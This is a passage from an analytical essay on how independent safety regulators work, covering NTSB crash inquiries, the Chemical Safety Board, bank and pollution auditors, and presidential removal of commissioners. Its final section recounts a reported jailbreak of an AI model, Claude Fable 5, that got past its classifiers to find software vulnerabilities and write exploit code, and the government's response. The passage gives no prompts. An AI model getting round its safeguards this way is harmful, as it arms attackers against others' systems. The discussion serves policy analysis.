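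The NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, had by then commissioned a review from the research organisation RAND, which released it in December 1999. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the party system worked well in most circumstances, despite conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation or seem to damage it. They thought the risk was growing because companies stood to lose more in court and in reputation after a crash. They wanted the NTSB to bring experts from government laboratories and universities into the party process, and to train its own staff better. Lebow had told Congress earlier that year that NTSB employees worked 52 hours a week, against an industry average of 42, and that 40% of the most experienced said they were getting no training.

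The NTSB followed only part of this advice. By 2007 it had a formal agreement with NASA and close ties to several defence laboratories, but their experts mostly played a peripheral role in its investigations. Its own staff was also stretched. In 2005 its investigators travelled to 62% of fatal aircraft crashes in the United States, down from 75% in 2001.

Defenders of the party system argue that the parties check one another. An airline gains if the aircraft was at fault and the manufacturer gains if the pilots were, so each has a reason to expose what the other would hide. This is plausible when the parties disagree about who is to blame, but less so when the same finding would hurt them all. While the NTSB was investigating the 1991 crash of a United Airlines 737 in Colorado, Boeing and United found another 737 with rudder trouble and ran tests on it before telling the agency. Yet Boeing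 later volunteered test results showing that the 737's rudder could jam, which led to a redesign costing well over $100 million. The parties' record is mixed, so an investigator cannot know in advance whether a party will be forthcoming.

The usual parties all have reasons to avoid grounding a whole fleet. The manufacturer and the airlines lose money, and the FAA has to admit that it approved an unsafe design. Only the unions might push hard for a grounding, but their members also need the aircraft to fly.

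### The assumption behind the 737 MAX

The NTSB took part in both 737 MAX investigations as the representative of the country that designed the aircraft, but it led neither because the crashes happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Ethiopia sent the recorders from the second crash to France's accident investigators, so the NTSB did not control the most important evidence during the four days in March 2019 when the FAA was deciding whether to ground the MAX.

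On 26 September 2019 the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations about how Boeing had decided that a failure of MCAS would not be catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. It tested this by making the stabiliser move on its own in a simulator and watching how pilots responded. But it had not simulated the failed sensor that would make MCAS move the stabiliser in a real flight.

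Boeing had tested how pilots responded to MCAS pushing the nose down, but without the other symptoms that appeared in both accidents. The false reading also made the captain's control column shake, warning of a stall, and caused the instruments to show conflicting speeds and altitudes. The crews had to work out which alarms mattered while MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing repeat its MAX assessments with all the alerts included, and to apply the same check to other airliners. It also asked for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots. Congress addressed the same concern in the 2020 Act.

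This was good independent judgment because it identified the weak point in both Boeing's analysis and the FAA's own estimate that one crew in 100 would fail. But it came 332 days after the first crash and 200 days after the second, long after the fleet was grounded. Indonesian investigators had published the Lion Air flight data, which showed the control column shaking, in November 2018. Someone with those data and Boeing's safety assessment could in principle have made the same comparison before the Ethiopian crash.

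### Boeing and the missing records

After a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, the NTSB soon had strong physical evidence. A schoolteacher found the plug in his garden near Portland, and the lack of damage around its bolt holes indicated that the bolts had been missing before it moved. A photograph Boeing workers had shared showed the plug back in place at the factory, with no bolts in the visible positions.

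The NTSB then needed to know who had removed the plug and why nobody had recorded it. On 6 March its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that after two months Boeing had still not given investigators the names of the 25 people on the factory's door team. Boeing supplied the names that day. A week later she wrote to the senators that Boeing still could not say who had done the work. The company had found no records of it, and its security cameras had recorded over the footage.

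A subpoena could not have solved this, because it can only obtain records that exist. The aircraft's cockpit voice recorder also had no record of the accident, because it kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the accident before anyone switched it off. An investigator's independence depends partly on rules made years earlier about what a company must record and how long it must keep it.

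In June 2024 a Boeing executive gave reporters details of the investigation and discussed the possible cause, both of which the party rules forbid. The NTSB barred Boeing from seeing the information the inquiry produced and from questioning witnesses at a hearing that August. It also said it would subpoena any records it needed. Boeing remained a party to the investigation, so the NTSB still had the help of people who knew how the factory worked.

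The NTSB voted on the cause in June 2025. It blamed Boeing for failing to adequately train, guide and supervise its factory workers, and named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor. By then the FAA had been limiting Boeing's production for 17 months.

### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was on a published route that followed the Potomac River and passed beneath the approach to one of the airport's runways. NTSB investigators calculated that a helicopter at the route's maximum height could pass as little as 75 feet below a landing airliner.

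They also examined existing records of air traffic near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. Helicopters and airliners had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times. In 85 of these cases, about two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

On 11 March, 41 days after the collision, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations to close that part of the route whenever airliners were using the runway involved, and to find another route for helicopters. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7613* (2026) says the Department of Transportation and the FAA "promptly implemented" them, but the FAA had already temporarily restricted helicopters there two days after the collision. The NTSB's work supplied the evidence for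 making the restriction permanent.

The board criticized the FAA much more heavily in its findings of 27 January 2026. It found that the FAA had put the helicopter route too close to the runway approach, had not regularly reviewed its routes or the available data, and had failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. It also faulted air traffic control for relying too much on pilots to see and avoid one another, and the Army for not making sure its pilots understood the errors in their altimeters. An investigator inside the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, would have found it difficult to list the FAA's failures first.

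The existing data did show the danger here, unlike in most of the dangerous cases in the example of the 100 alarms. The FAA had not studied the data properly, and the NTSB contributed by having people with no stake in the old route count the close encounters. A new review of existing data can be enough if the data already show the danger.

The NTSB also issued 50 recommendations. The most disputed one is about ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions that other aircraft broadcast. The FAA had not acted on the board's earlier advice about this equipment, and the board listed that failure as a contributing factor. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the board's simulations indicated such a system could have warned the airline crew 59 seconds before the collision.

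The Senate unanimously passed a bill in December 2025 that would require the equipment, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House. The House passed its own bill by 396 votes to 10 in April 2026. The two chambers had not agreed on a final text by late July, according to Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said the agency could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer that Congress direct it. The FAA closed a stretch of river to helicopters within days, but Congress has been split for months over equipping thousands of aircraft, which costs money.

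### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the CSB in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 and modelled it on the NTSB. The President nominates up to five members, who need the Senate's consent and serve five-year terms. The board can enter plants and issue subpoenas. Its conclusions cannot be used as evidence in a suit for damages. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must answer its recommendations within 180 days, twice as long as the Secretary of Transportation has to answer the NTSB's.

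The CSB did not start work until 1998, and for most of its history it has had roughly 40 employees, about a tenth as many as the NTSB. Until 2020, companies had no general duty to report accidents to it. The 1990 law required the board to write a reporting rule, but the board did so only after a court ordered it to.

The Chemical Safety Board's best-known investigation began on 23 March 2005 at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas. Workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while an instrument wrongly showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The dead were in or near temporary office trailers that BP had allowed close to the unit. Two more serious accidents followed at the refinery that summer.

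On 17 August the CSB issued the first urgent recommendation in its history, asking BP to set up an independent panel to examine safety at all five of its US refineries. BP agreed, and James Baker, a former secretary of state, led the panel. In January 2007 it reported serious weaknesses at all five. One was that BP had judged safety largely by how often workers were injured, which is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. A second urgent recommendation led the American Petroleum Institute to publish new guidance on where to put trailers.

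The CSB got a useful result from a company it could not command. BP was already facing lawsuits, a criminal investigation and heavy press coverage, so refusing would have made its position worse. But the recommendation produced a study of the danger and did not itself remove any of it. In 2009 OSHA, a regulator with the power to impose fines that the CSB lacks, proposed fining BP $87 million, mainly for hazards at Texas City that the company had failed to correct after the explosion.

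The CSB has had a harder time with the regulators. In 2006 it asked OSHA for a national standard on combustible dust, which can explode when it hangs in the air inside a factory. In February 2008 sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people. OSHA started work on a rule in 2009 but dropped it in 2017. The law required OSHA only to answer the recommendation, which it had done.

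### Why similar powers had different results

Much of the difference comes from what the recipient can do. The FAA can issue a binding directive about one aircraft model in a day. OSHA usually has to write a rule for thousands of varied workplaces, and Congress's auditors found in 2012 that its standards took more than seven years on average. BP could appoint a panel without anyone's permission, and it responded to the CSB quickly. This suggests the quality of the CSB's evidence was not the main obstacle.

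The CSB also has less control over evidence than the NTSB. The law requires airliners to carry crash-resistant recorders, and the NTSB's inquiries normally take priority over those of other federal agencies. A chemical plant's data usually stay on the company's computers. After a fertiliser depot exploded in West, Texas, in 2013, the CSB's chairman complained that criminal investigators had kept his staff away and irreversibly altered the site. The drilling company Transocean resisted the CSB's subpoenas over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, and the appeal court did not rule for the board until 2014.

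Money and public attention probably also matter. An unexplained crash can frighten passengers away from every airline using that aircraft model, so the industry has a reason to want the cause found. Refiners probably face less of this pressure, because few customers know which refinery made their petrol. The NTSB can also borrow specialists from the parties to its investigations, while the CSB has no comparable way to supplement its small staff.

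### What can arrive in time

| Event | First formal recommendation | Days after the event | What had already stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian Airlines crash, March 2019 | Retest assumptions about pilots | 200 | The FAA had grounded the MAX |
| Texas City explosion, March 2005 | Appoint an independent safety panel | 147 | The explosion had wrecked the unit |
| Washington collision, January 2025 | Restrict the helicopter route | 41 | The FAA had temporarily restricted helicopters |

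Recommendations did not stop the activity first in any of these cases. An investigator can establish facts faster than causes. It can secure the wreckage, read a recorder and publish what it has verified within days, and a regulator may need little more than that to decide on a halt. In March 2019 the FAA was waiting for a refined flight path and one part from the wreckage, not for a finding of probable cause. The full report usually takes at least a year.

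The other limit is that investigators normally start after something has gone wrong. Hamaoka's earthquake figures had not caused an accident, so no accident board would have looked at them. The NTSB may investigate incidents as well as accidents, but it has to learn about them and have staff free to study them. The close encounters over the Potomac were in the records for more than three years before NTSB staff counted them. The House bill includes a section on notification of such encounters and analysis of the data.

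## What erodes a regulator's independence?

A regulator can lose its independence when its staff come to share the outlook of the firms they check, when the firms choose and pay the people who check them, or when politicians can dismiss its leaders over a decision. The evidence is strongest on payment. In a randomised experiment in India, pollution auditors became 80% less likely to report a dirty plant as clean once the plants no longer chose or paid them and other experts rechecked their work. Legal protection from political control has become much weaker in the United States. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the President may dismiss members of one regulatory commission without cause, and the reasoning probably also applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

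### The New York Fed's bank supervisors

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks on behalf of the Federal Reserve. In late spring 2009, after the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked Columbia finance professor David Beim to study systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one bank will spread through the whole system. Beim (2014) described the request to the Senate.

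Beim found that the culture was too risk-averse to respond quickly to new problems. A number of people believed that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, which made them less thorough in looking for problems and less forceful in pursuing them. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim put the remark in a footnote. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), he said that senior officers asked him to remove it but gave no argument for doing so, and that he refused.

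Beim reported what people inside one institution thought, and he had no second institution to compare it with. A footnote quoting one manager can't show how often deference led supervisors to miss something. But the manager's remark suggests that deference can set in within three weeks. The NRC limits how long a resident inspector may stay at a plant because it expects closeness to build up over years. If supervisors start deferring within weeks, they are probably learning it from their colleagues, and moving them to another bank every few years would do little to prevent it.

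The complaint also continued after the study. *Senate Hearing 113-570* includes a 2014 statement that, based on former employees' accounts, the New York Fed seemed to be back to "business as usual".

### The same banks under two sets of examiners

Many American banks hold a state charter and answer to both a state and a federal supervisor. After the Riegle Act of 1994, a law meant to reduce paperwork, the two could take turns examining a healthy bank, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two supervisors judged the same banks under the same rules.

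Each examination covers the bank's capital, loan quality, management, earnings, ready cash and exposure to market movements, and ends in a rating from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concern). The two sides take turns on a fixed schedule, so neither should regularly arrive when the bank is in worse shape. If one side still gives worse ratings on average, the difference comes from the examiners. Feinstein needed a statistical model to distinguish careless nuclear inspectors from well-run plants, but here the rotation largely separates the examiners' strictness from the bank's condition.

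The data cover examinations from 1996 to 2010. In the 2013 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues divided the rating changes as follows:

| Change in a bank's rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Federal examiners made about 16 downgrades for every 10 by state examiners. Most examinations leave the rating unchanged, so the average movement is small. The average bank's rating worsened by about 0.07 points at a federal examination, and the next state examination reversed about 0.05 points of that. Switching to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation in a single bank's ratings over time. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion.

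Banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans in the quarters after a federal examination. Some seem to have tidied up their accounts before the federal examiners arrived. If so, the ratings understate the real difference in strictness.

The study's other results count against the explanation that federal examiners were simply too harsh. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures and costlier ones, and banks that state and federal examiners rated further apart were more likely to get into severe trouble later. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the rotation, because nobody assigned lenient examiners to states at random.

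Agarwal and colleagues trace the leniency mainly to state examiners' concern for the local economy. State examiners were most lenient, relative to federal ones, when the local economy was doing badly, which is when weak banks most need attention. State agencies also had less money and fewer skilled staff. The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that examiners go easy on banks that might later hire them. They did not measure how well examiners knew the bankers, so the study cannot show whether familiarity made them lenient.

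Replacing one state examiner with another would not change this, because the new examiner would work for the same state and worry about the same jobs. An examiner from a different institution helps more, apparently especially when working alongside the state examiner rather than taking turns. Before the rotation began, both supervisors examined banks in every cycle, and supervision was stricter than it was under the rotation.

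### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure its pollution and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules included sensible safeguards. The regulator certified the auditors and could strike off anyone who filed a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

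Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants in the state's two largest cities that were eligible for these private audits, and assigned 233 of them at random to the new system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued to choose and pay their auditors. The new system worked like this:

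1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant could not dismiss it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without notice, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

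To learn how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the other plants near the end of the second year. They did not warn the auditors or give the results to the regulator.

Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The results were worse for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. Duflo and colleagues write in a later summary that auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%. The auditors reported nearly three-quarters of the plants as just below the limit, but only 19% were in that range.

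On these figures, the regulator learned little from a clean report. If all 7 warnings in every 100 reports were correct, then 52 (59 minus 7) of the 93 plants with clean reports were over the limit. A clean report should therefore have lowered the regulator's estimate of the chance of a violation only from 59% to 56%. The operator in the example of the 100 alarms was also biased, but the regulator learned more from its reports.

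Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Its auditors reported pollution levels 50% to 70% higher than auditors under the old system did. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully where the central fund paid it, so the improvement came from the arrangement rather than from better auditors. Some bias remained, since reported levels still clustered a little below the limit.

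Plants under the new system then cut their pollution. Researchers measured pollution at 408 of the plants about six months after the last audits. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others, or 28% lower according to the summary. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution, the regulator's priority. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for readings far above the limit, so the dirtiest plants had the strongest reason to cut pollution. If the regulator had lacked the power to impose these penalties, truthful reports might not have reduced pollution.

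The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Accuracy improved further when the bonuses began, but the researchers had no comparison group for that step. They warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. Pollution is unusually easy to recheck because a second team can take the same measurement at the same pipe, whereas an engineer's judgment that a crack can safely wait until the next refuelling can't be checked that way.

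Still, other regulators can learn from the old system's failures. Gujarat already required official approval of auditors and limited how long they could serve one client, but neither kept them honest. The FAA's power to approve Boeing's designees is a similar safeguard. Designees are employees and do not compete for contracts as the auditors did, but Boeing selects and pays them. The FAA's recent comparison of its own inspections with Boeing's resembled the repeat readings, but Boeing knew about the comparison, which has since ended.

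The state government adopted the new system in January 2015. The experiment's payments came from money raised for the study, so a permanent scheme needs another source of funding. Charging every plant the same fee would work, as long as a better report couldn't lower a plant's fee.

### Pressure from the White House

On 13 June 2025, President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the NRC. He was the first commissioner any president had fired since the agency began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The Senate had confirmed him in 2024 for a term that ran into 2029.

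The email to Hanson gave no reason. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) quotes a White House spokeswoman as saying that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". Hanson said the President had acted without cause and against the law. The NRC said it could carry on with fewer than five commissioners, as it had before.

Two executive orders had already tightened White House control. The first, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (18 February 2025), let the President's budget office oversee how independent agencies write their rules. The second, issued in May, required the NRC to set shorter deadlines for licensing reactors and to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy about limits on radiation exposure.

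The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, objects in *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* that both departments have an interest in speeding up AI adoption and lack relevant experience with exposure limits. The point about experience is weak, because the Energy Department runs nuclear sites and limits its own workers' exposure. The conflict of interest is more serious. Japan took its regulator out of METI for a similar reason, though that regulator had been part of the ministry, which is a much closer tie than consulting a department.

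### The ruling in Trump v. Slaughter

Hanson's was one of dozens of such dismissals. In March 2025 Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democrat from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The law allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but he gave no cause, the ABA Journal reports. Lower courts ruled for Slaughter under a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, in which the Supreme Court had upheld this protection for FTC commissioners.

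On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority argued that the Constitution gives the executive power to the President alone. In the majority's view, officials who use that power act on the President's behalf and must answer to the President, who can ensure this only by being free to dismiss them. The majority counted the FTC's powers to write binding rules, decide cases and sue companies as executive power.

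The Court ruled only on the FTC, but the NRC also writes binding rules and orders plants to shut down. The Congressional Research Service thinks the President can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause.

It is less clear how the ruling affects the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board. They mainly investigate and make recommendations, and the Court declined to say exactly where executive power begins. But both have some authority over private parties, so their members' protection from dismissal may not survive a challenge. The Chemical Safety Board has written a binding rule on reporting accidents, and the NTSB decides appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended or revoked. The ruling changes little for the FAA or the government's AI testing centre, because each belongs to a department whose head the President could always dismiss.

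The Federal Reserve kept its protection in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four. The Court relied on the central bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow, because the administration had not given Lisa Cook, a member of the Fed's board, a chance to argue her case. Freedom from the President also does not guarantee independence from industry. The Federal Reserve had that freedom when Beim found its New York supervisors deferring to banks.

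### Should a President control the regulator?

Chief Justice John Roberts based the ruling on accountability to voters. If the President can dismiss regulators, voters who dislike their decisions can punish the President. Otherwise, no one answerable for those decisions can be voted out. This argument has force in safety regulation. A needless shutdown raises the price of electricity, and an over-cautious regulator can keep useful reactors from being built, as Trump accused the NRC of doing in his order on the agency. How much risk a country should accept in return for cheaper power is a question of values, which nuclear engineers have no special authority to settle.

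The opposing argument starts from Congress's assumption, when it created many agencies after 1935, that they would have some independence from the White House (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, and the three dissenters all suggested that Congress might never have granted the agencies such broad powers without that assumption. Congress cannot easily take those powers back, because a President would probably veto the attempt and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The dissenters also pointed out that the Constitution contains no clause on removing officials and that independent commissions date to 1887.

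Some supporters of nuclear power also objected to Hanson's removal. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body, warned that dismissing commissioners without cause creates uncertainty that could delay new reactors.

Accountability to voters is a good reason to let elected leaders decide how much risk to accept, but not to let them influence the estimate of that risk. Whether a reactor lid has corroded, for example, is a physical fact. The power to dismiss regulators can affect both judgments. A commissioner who fears losing the job over a shutdown could say openly that the danger is worth accepting, or could quietly settle for a lower estimate of the danger. People outside the agency would struggle to tell which had happened.

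Japan's law tries to protect commissioners' independence, partly by requiring both houses of the Diet to agree before a commissioner can be dismissed. The United States could not copy that rule, because in *Myers* (1926) the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before the President could dismiss a postmaster. *Humphrey's Executor* once limited how *Myers* applied to commissions, but it no longer does.

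The lost protection guarded against pressure from the President but not from industry. The NRC's commissioners had it when the agency let Davis-Besse's owner delay a shutdown.

### What US law still protects

The table draws mostly on the Congressional Research Service's analysis of 2 July 2026. The entry on the two accident boards is an inference from the Court's reasoning.

| Protection | Position after the ruling |
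|---|---|
| FTC members: removal only for cause | Void |
| NRC members: removal only for cause | Probably void, though the Court did not rule on it |
| NTSB and Chemical Safety Board members: removal only for cause | Uncertain |
| Federal Reserve governors: removal only for cause | Holds |
| Senate consent to the President's nominees | Holds |
| Minimum number of members needed to act | Appears to hold; the NTSB has such a rule |
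| Set procedures for making rules and deciding cases | Hold |
| Job protection for agency staff | In doubt |

A quorum, the minimum number of members an agency needs to act, gives the Senate some control because it can refuse to confirm nominees until the agency has too few members. Congress could also require more than a simple majority for decisions, so that at least one member from the other party had to agree. Both rules would slow an agency down, which is a serious drawback when it may have only hours to decide on a halt. A quorum rule would also let a President who wanted an agency to do nothing disable it by dismissing enough members and nominating no replacements.

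Uncertainty about whether staff are still protected from dismissal could matter more than the commissioners' loss of protection. Staff, not the agencies' leaders, produced the FAA's risk estimate for the 737 MAX and drafted the NRC's order to close Davis-Besse. The Court left open whether the President can directly remove officials whom an agency's head appoints. The Congressional Research Service says the Court's reasoning could also extend to the civil service laws that protect ordinary employees. If it does, a President could dismiss the people who produce an unwelcome estimate as well as those who act on it.

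Congress could also create its own technical body, with experts who don't depend on the President for their jobs, to examine dangerous activities. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. GAO, Congress's audit office, is an existing example. The new body could publish a warning, but under the Court's reasoning it could not order a firm to stop.

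## On what evidence did the US government take AI models offline in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Their American developer, Anthropic, could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The evidence that prompted the order came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials say the government made its own assessment, but their accounts do not establish that any agency had reproduced Amazon's result before the order. After the order, government testers reportedly rejected Anthropic's first repair. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards.

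### Three days on the market

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations and block requests or answers that look dangerous.

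A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

Amazon's researchers told Anthropic about the jailbreak they had found. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

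Shortly after 1 p.m. on Friday, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information. A letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before it gave any foreign person access, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The letter was formally an export control, but Lutnick meant it to take the models offline. A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick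 replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

### The warning from Amazon

Amazon's researchers had used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon has not discussed its conversations with officials, but Anthropic's account and the news reports agree that Amazon's findings led to the order.

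Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so its warning is more credible because the problem it reported could cost it money, though Amazon also develops its own AI models. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, but the government restricted only Anthropic's. An administration official said the others did not reach the level that Mythos had set, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

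Officials may have had other evidence. Axios reports that at least five more companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it does not report what they said. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. If the Post is right, Amazon's findings may have given officials the opportunity to issue an order that part of the government already wanted.

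### Had any agency reproduced the result?

The Commerce Department had reviewed and tested Fable 5 before its release and found no significant concerns, according to people briefed on the discussions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The order therefore reversed the department's earlier view within days.

In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a White House official says that Amazon's findings were "run past" the NSA and that officials felt they had "proof". That could mean that NSA specialists repeated the test, or only that someone there read Amazon's report and found it convincing.

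Another US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. This is the most direct claim that anyone in government reproduced the jailbreak, but it is unclear from this claim whether the tests came before or after the order.

In July Jeffrey Kessler defended the order before a House committee. He heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member of Congress pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI). He said the government itself assesses the most capable models, but S&P Global's account gives no date or result for a CAISI test of Amazon's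 technique.

It remains unconfirmed whether an agency reproduced Amazon's jailbreak before the order. Officials had less than a day between Amazon's warning and their call to Anthropic, but British government testers had needed only a few hours to develop a different jailbreak of Fable 5. A skilled team with Amazon's instructions could probably have repeated its result by Friday lunchtime. But on the day of the order, Anthropic had received only verbal evidence from the government. Officials might have withheld test results to protect secrets, or they might have had no results to share.

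### What Anthropic disputed

Anthropic accepted that the technique got past a safeguard but denied that this made Fable 5 dangerous. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the order, described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Later that month, Anthropic reported that in its own tests several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. The first statement did not mention that Fable 5 had produced attack code, so it made Amazon's finding sound slightly milder than the later report did.

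These tests came from the company with the most to lose, but outside specialists reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She said the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system would normally ask. She was one of dozens of security experts who signed an open letter calling on the administration to "Free Fable", according to CyberScoop.

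None of this fully answers the government's concern. The tests show that what Amazon got out of Fable 5 was available elsewhere, but not how far the same technique would go on a harder task that only a model as capable as Fable 5 could do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos models, while officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous abilities. An independent tester could settle this by trying the technique on tasks that weaker models fail.

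An example with invented numbers shows why this second test matters. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models would give attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Testers find a narrow jailbreak in all 10 of these, and in 81 of the other 90, because almost every model has one. The chance that a model with a jailbreak is one of the dangerous 10 is then 10 in 91, or 11%, barely higher than the 10% chance before testing.

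Now suppose the testers check whether the jailbreak unlocks something no other available model can do. They get a positive result for 8 of the dangerous models and 9 of the others, so a model that tests positive has an 8 in 17 chance, or 47%, of being dangerous. In the example of the 100 alarms, a halt was the better choice when the chance of danger was above one in five, so this second result would justify a halt and the first would not.

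An official might reply that a cyberattack on banks or power grids would be far worse than the dangers in that example. If an attack did more than about nine times as much harm as a halt, an 11% chance would be enough to justify the halt. But the same reasoning would justify halting 91 of the 100 models. Anthropic made this point about the government's standard, saying that applying it across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

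### Who tested the repair

Senior Anthropic engineers reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA told it that its changes were not good enough. Anthropic then made further changes.

The final fix was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also interrupts harmless programming work more often, which makes Fable 5 less useful to people who write and defend software.

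CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after this change. Anthropic reports that they considered both versions "extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's summary of their opinion, not a finding they published. If the summary is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with an emergency, although safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap worth closing.

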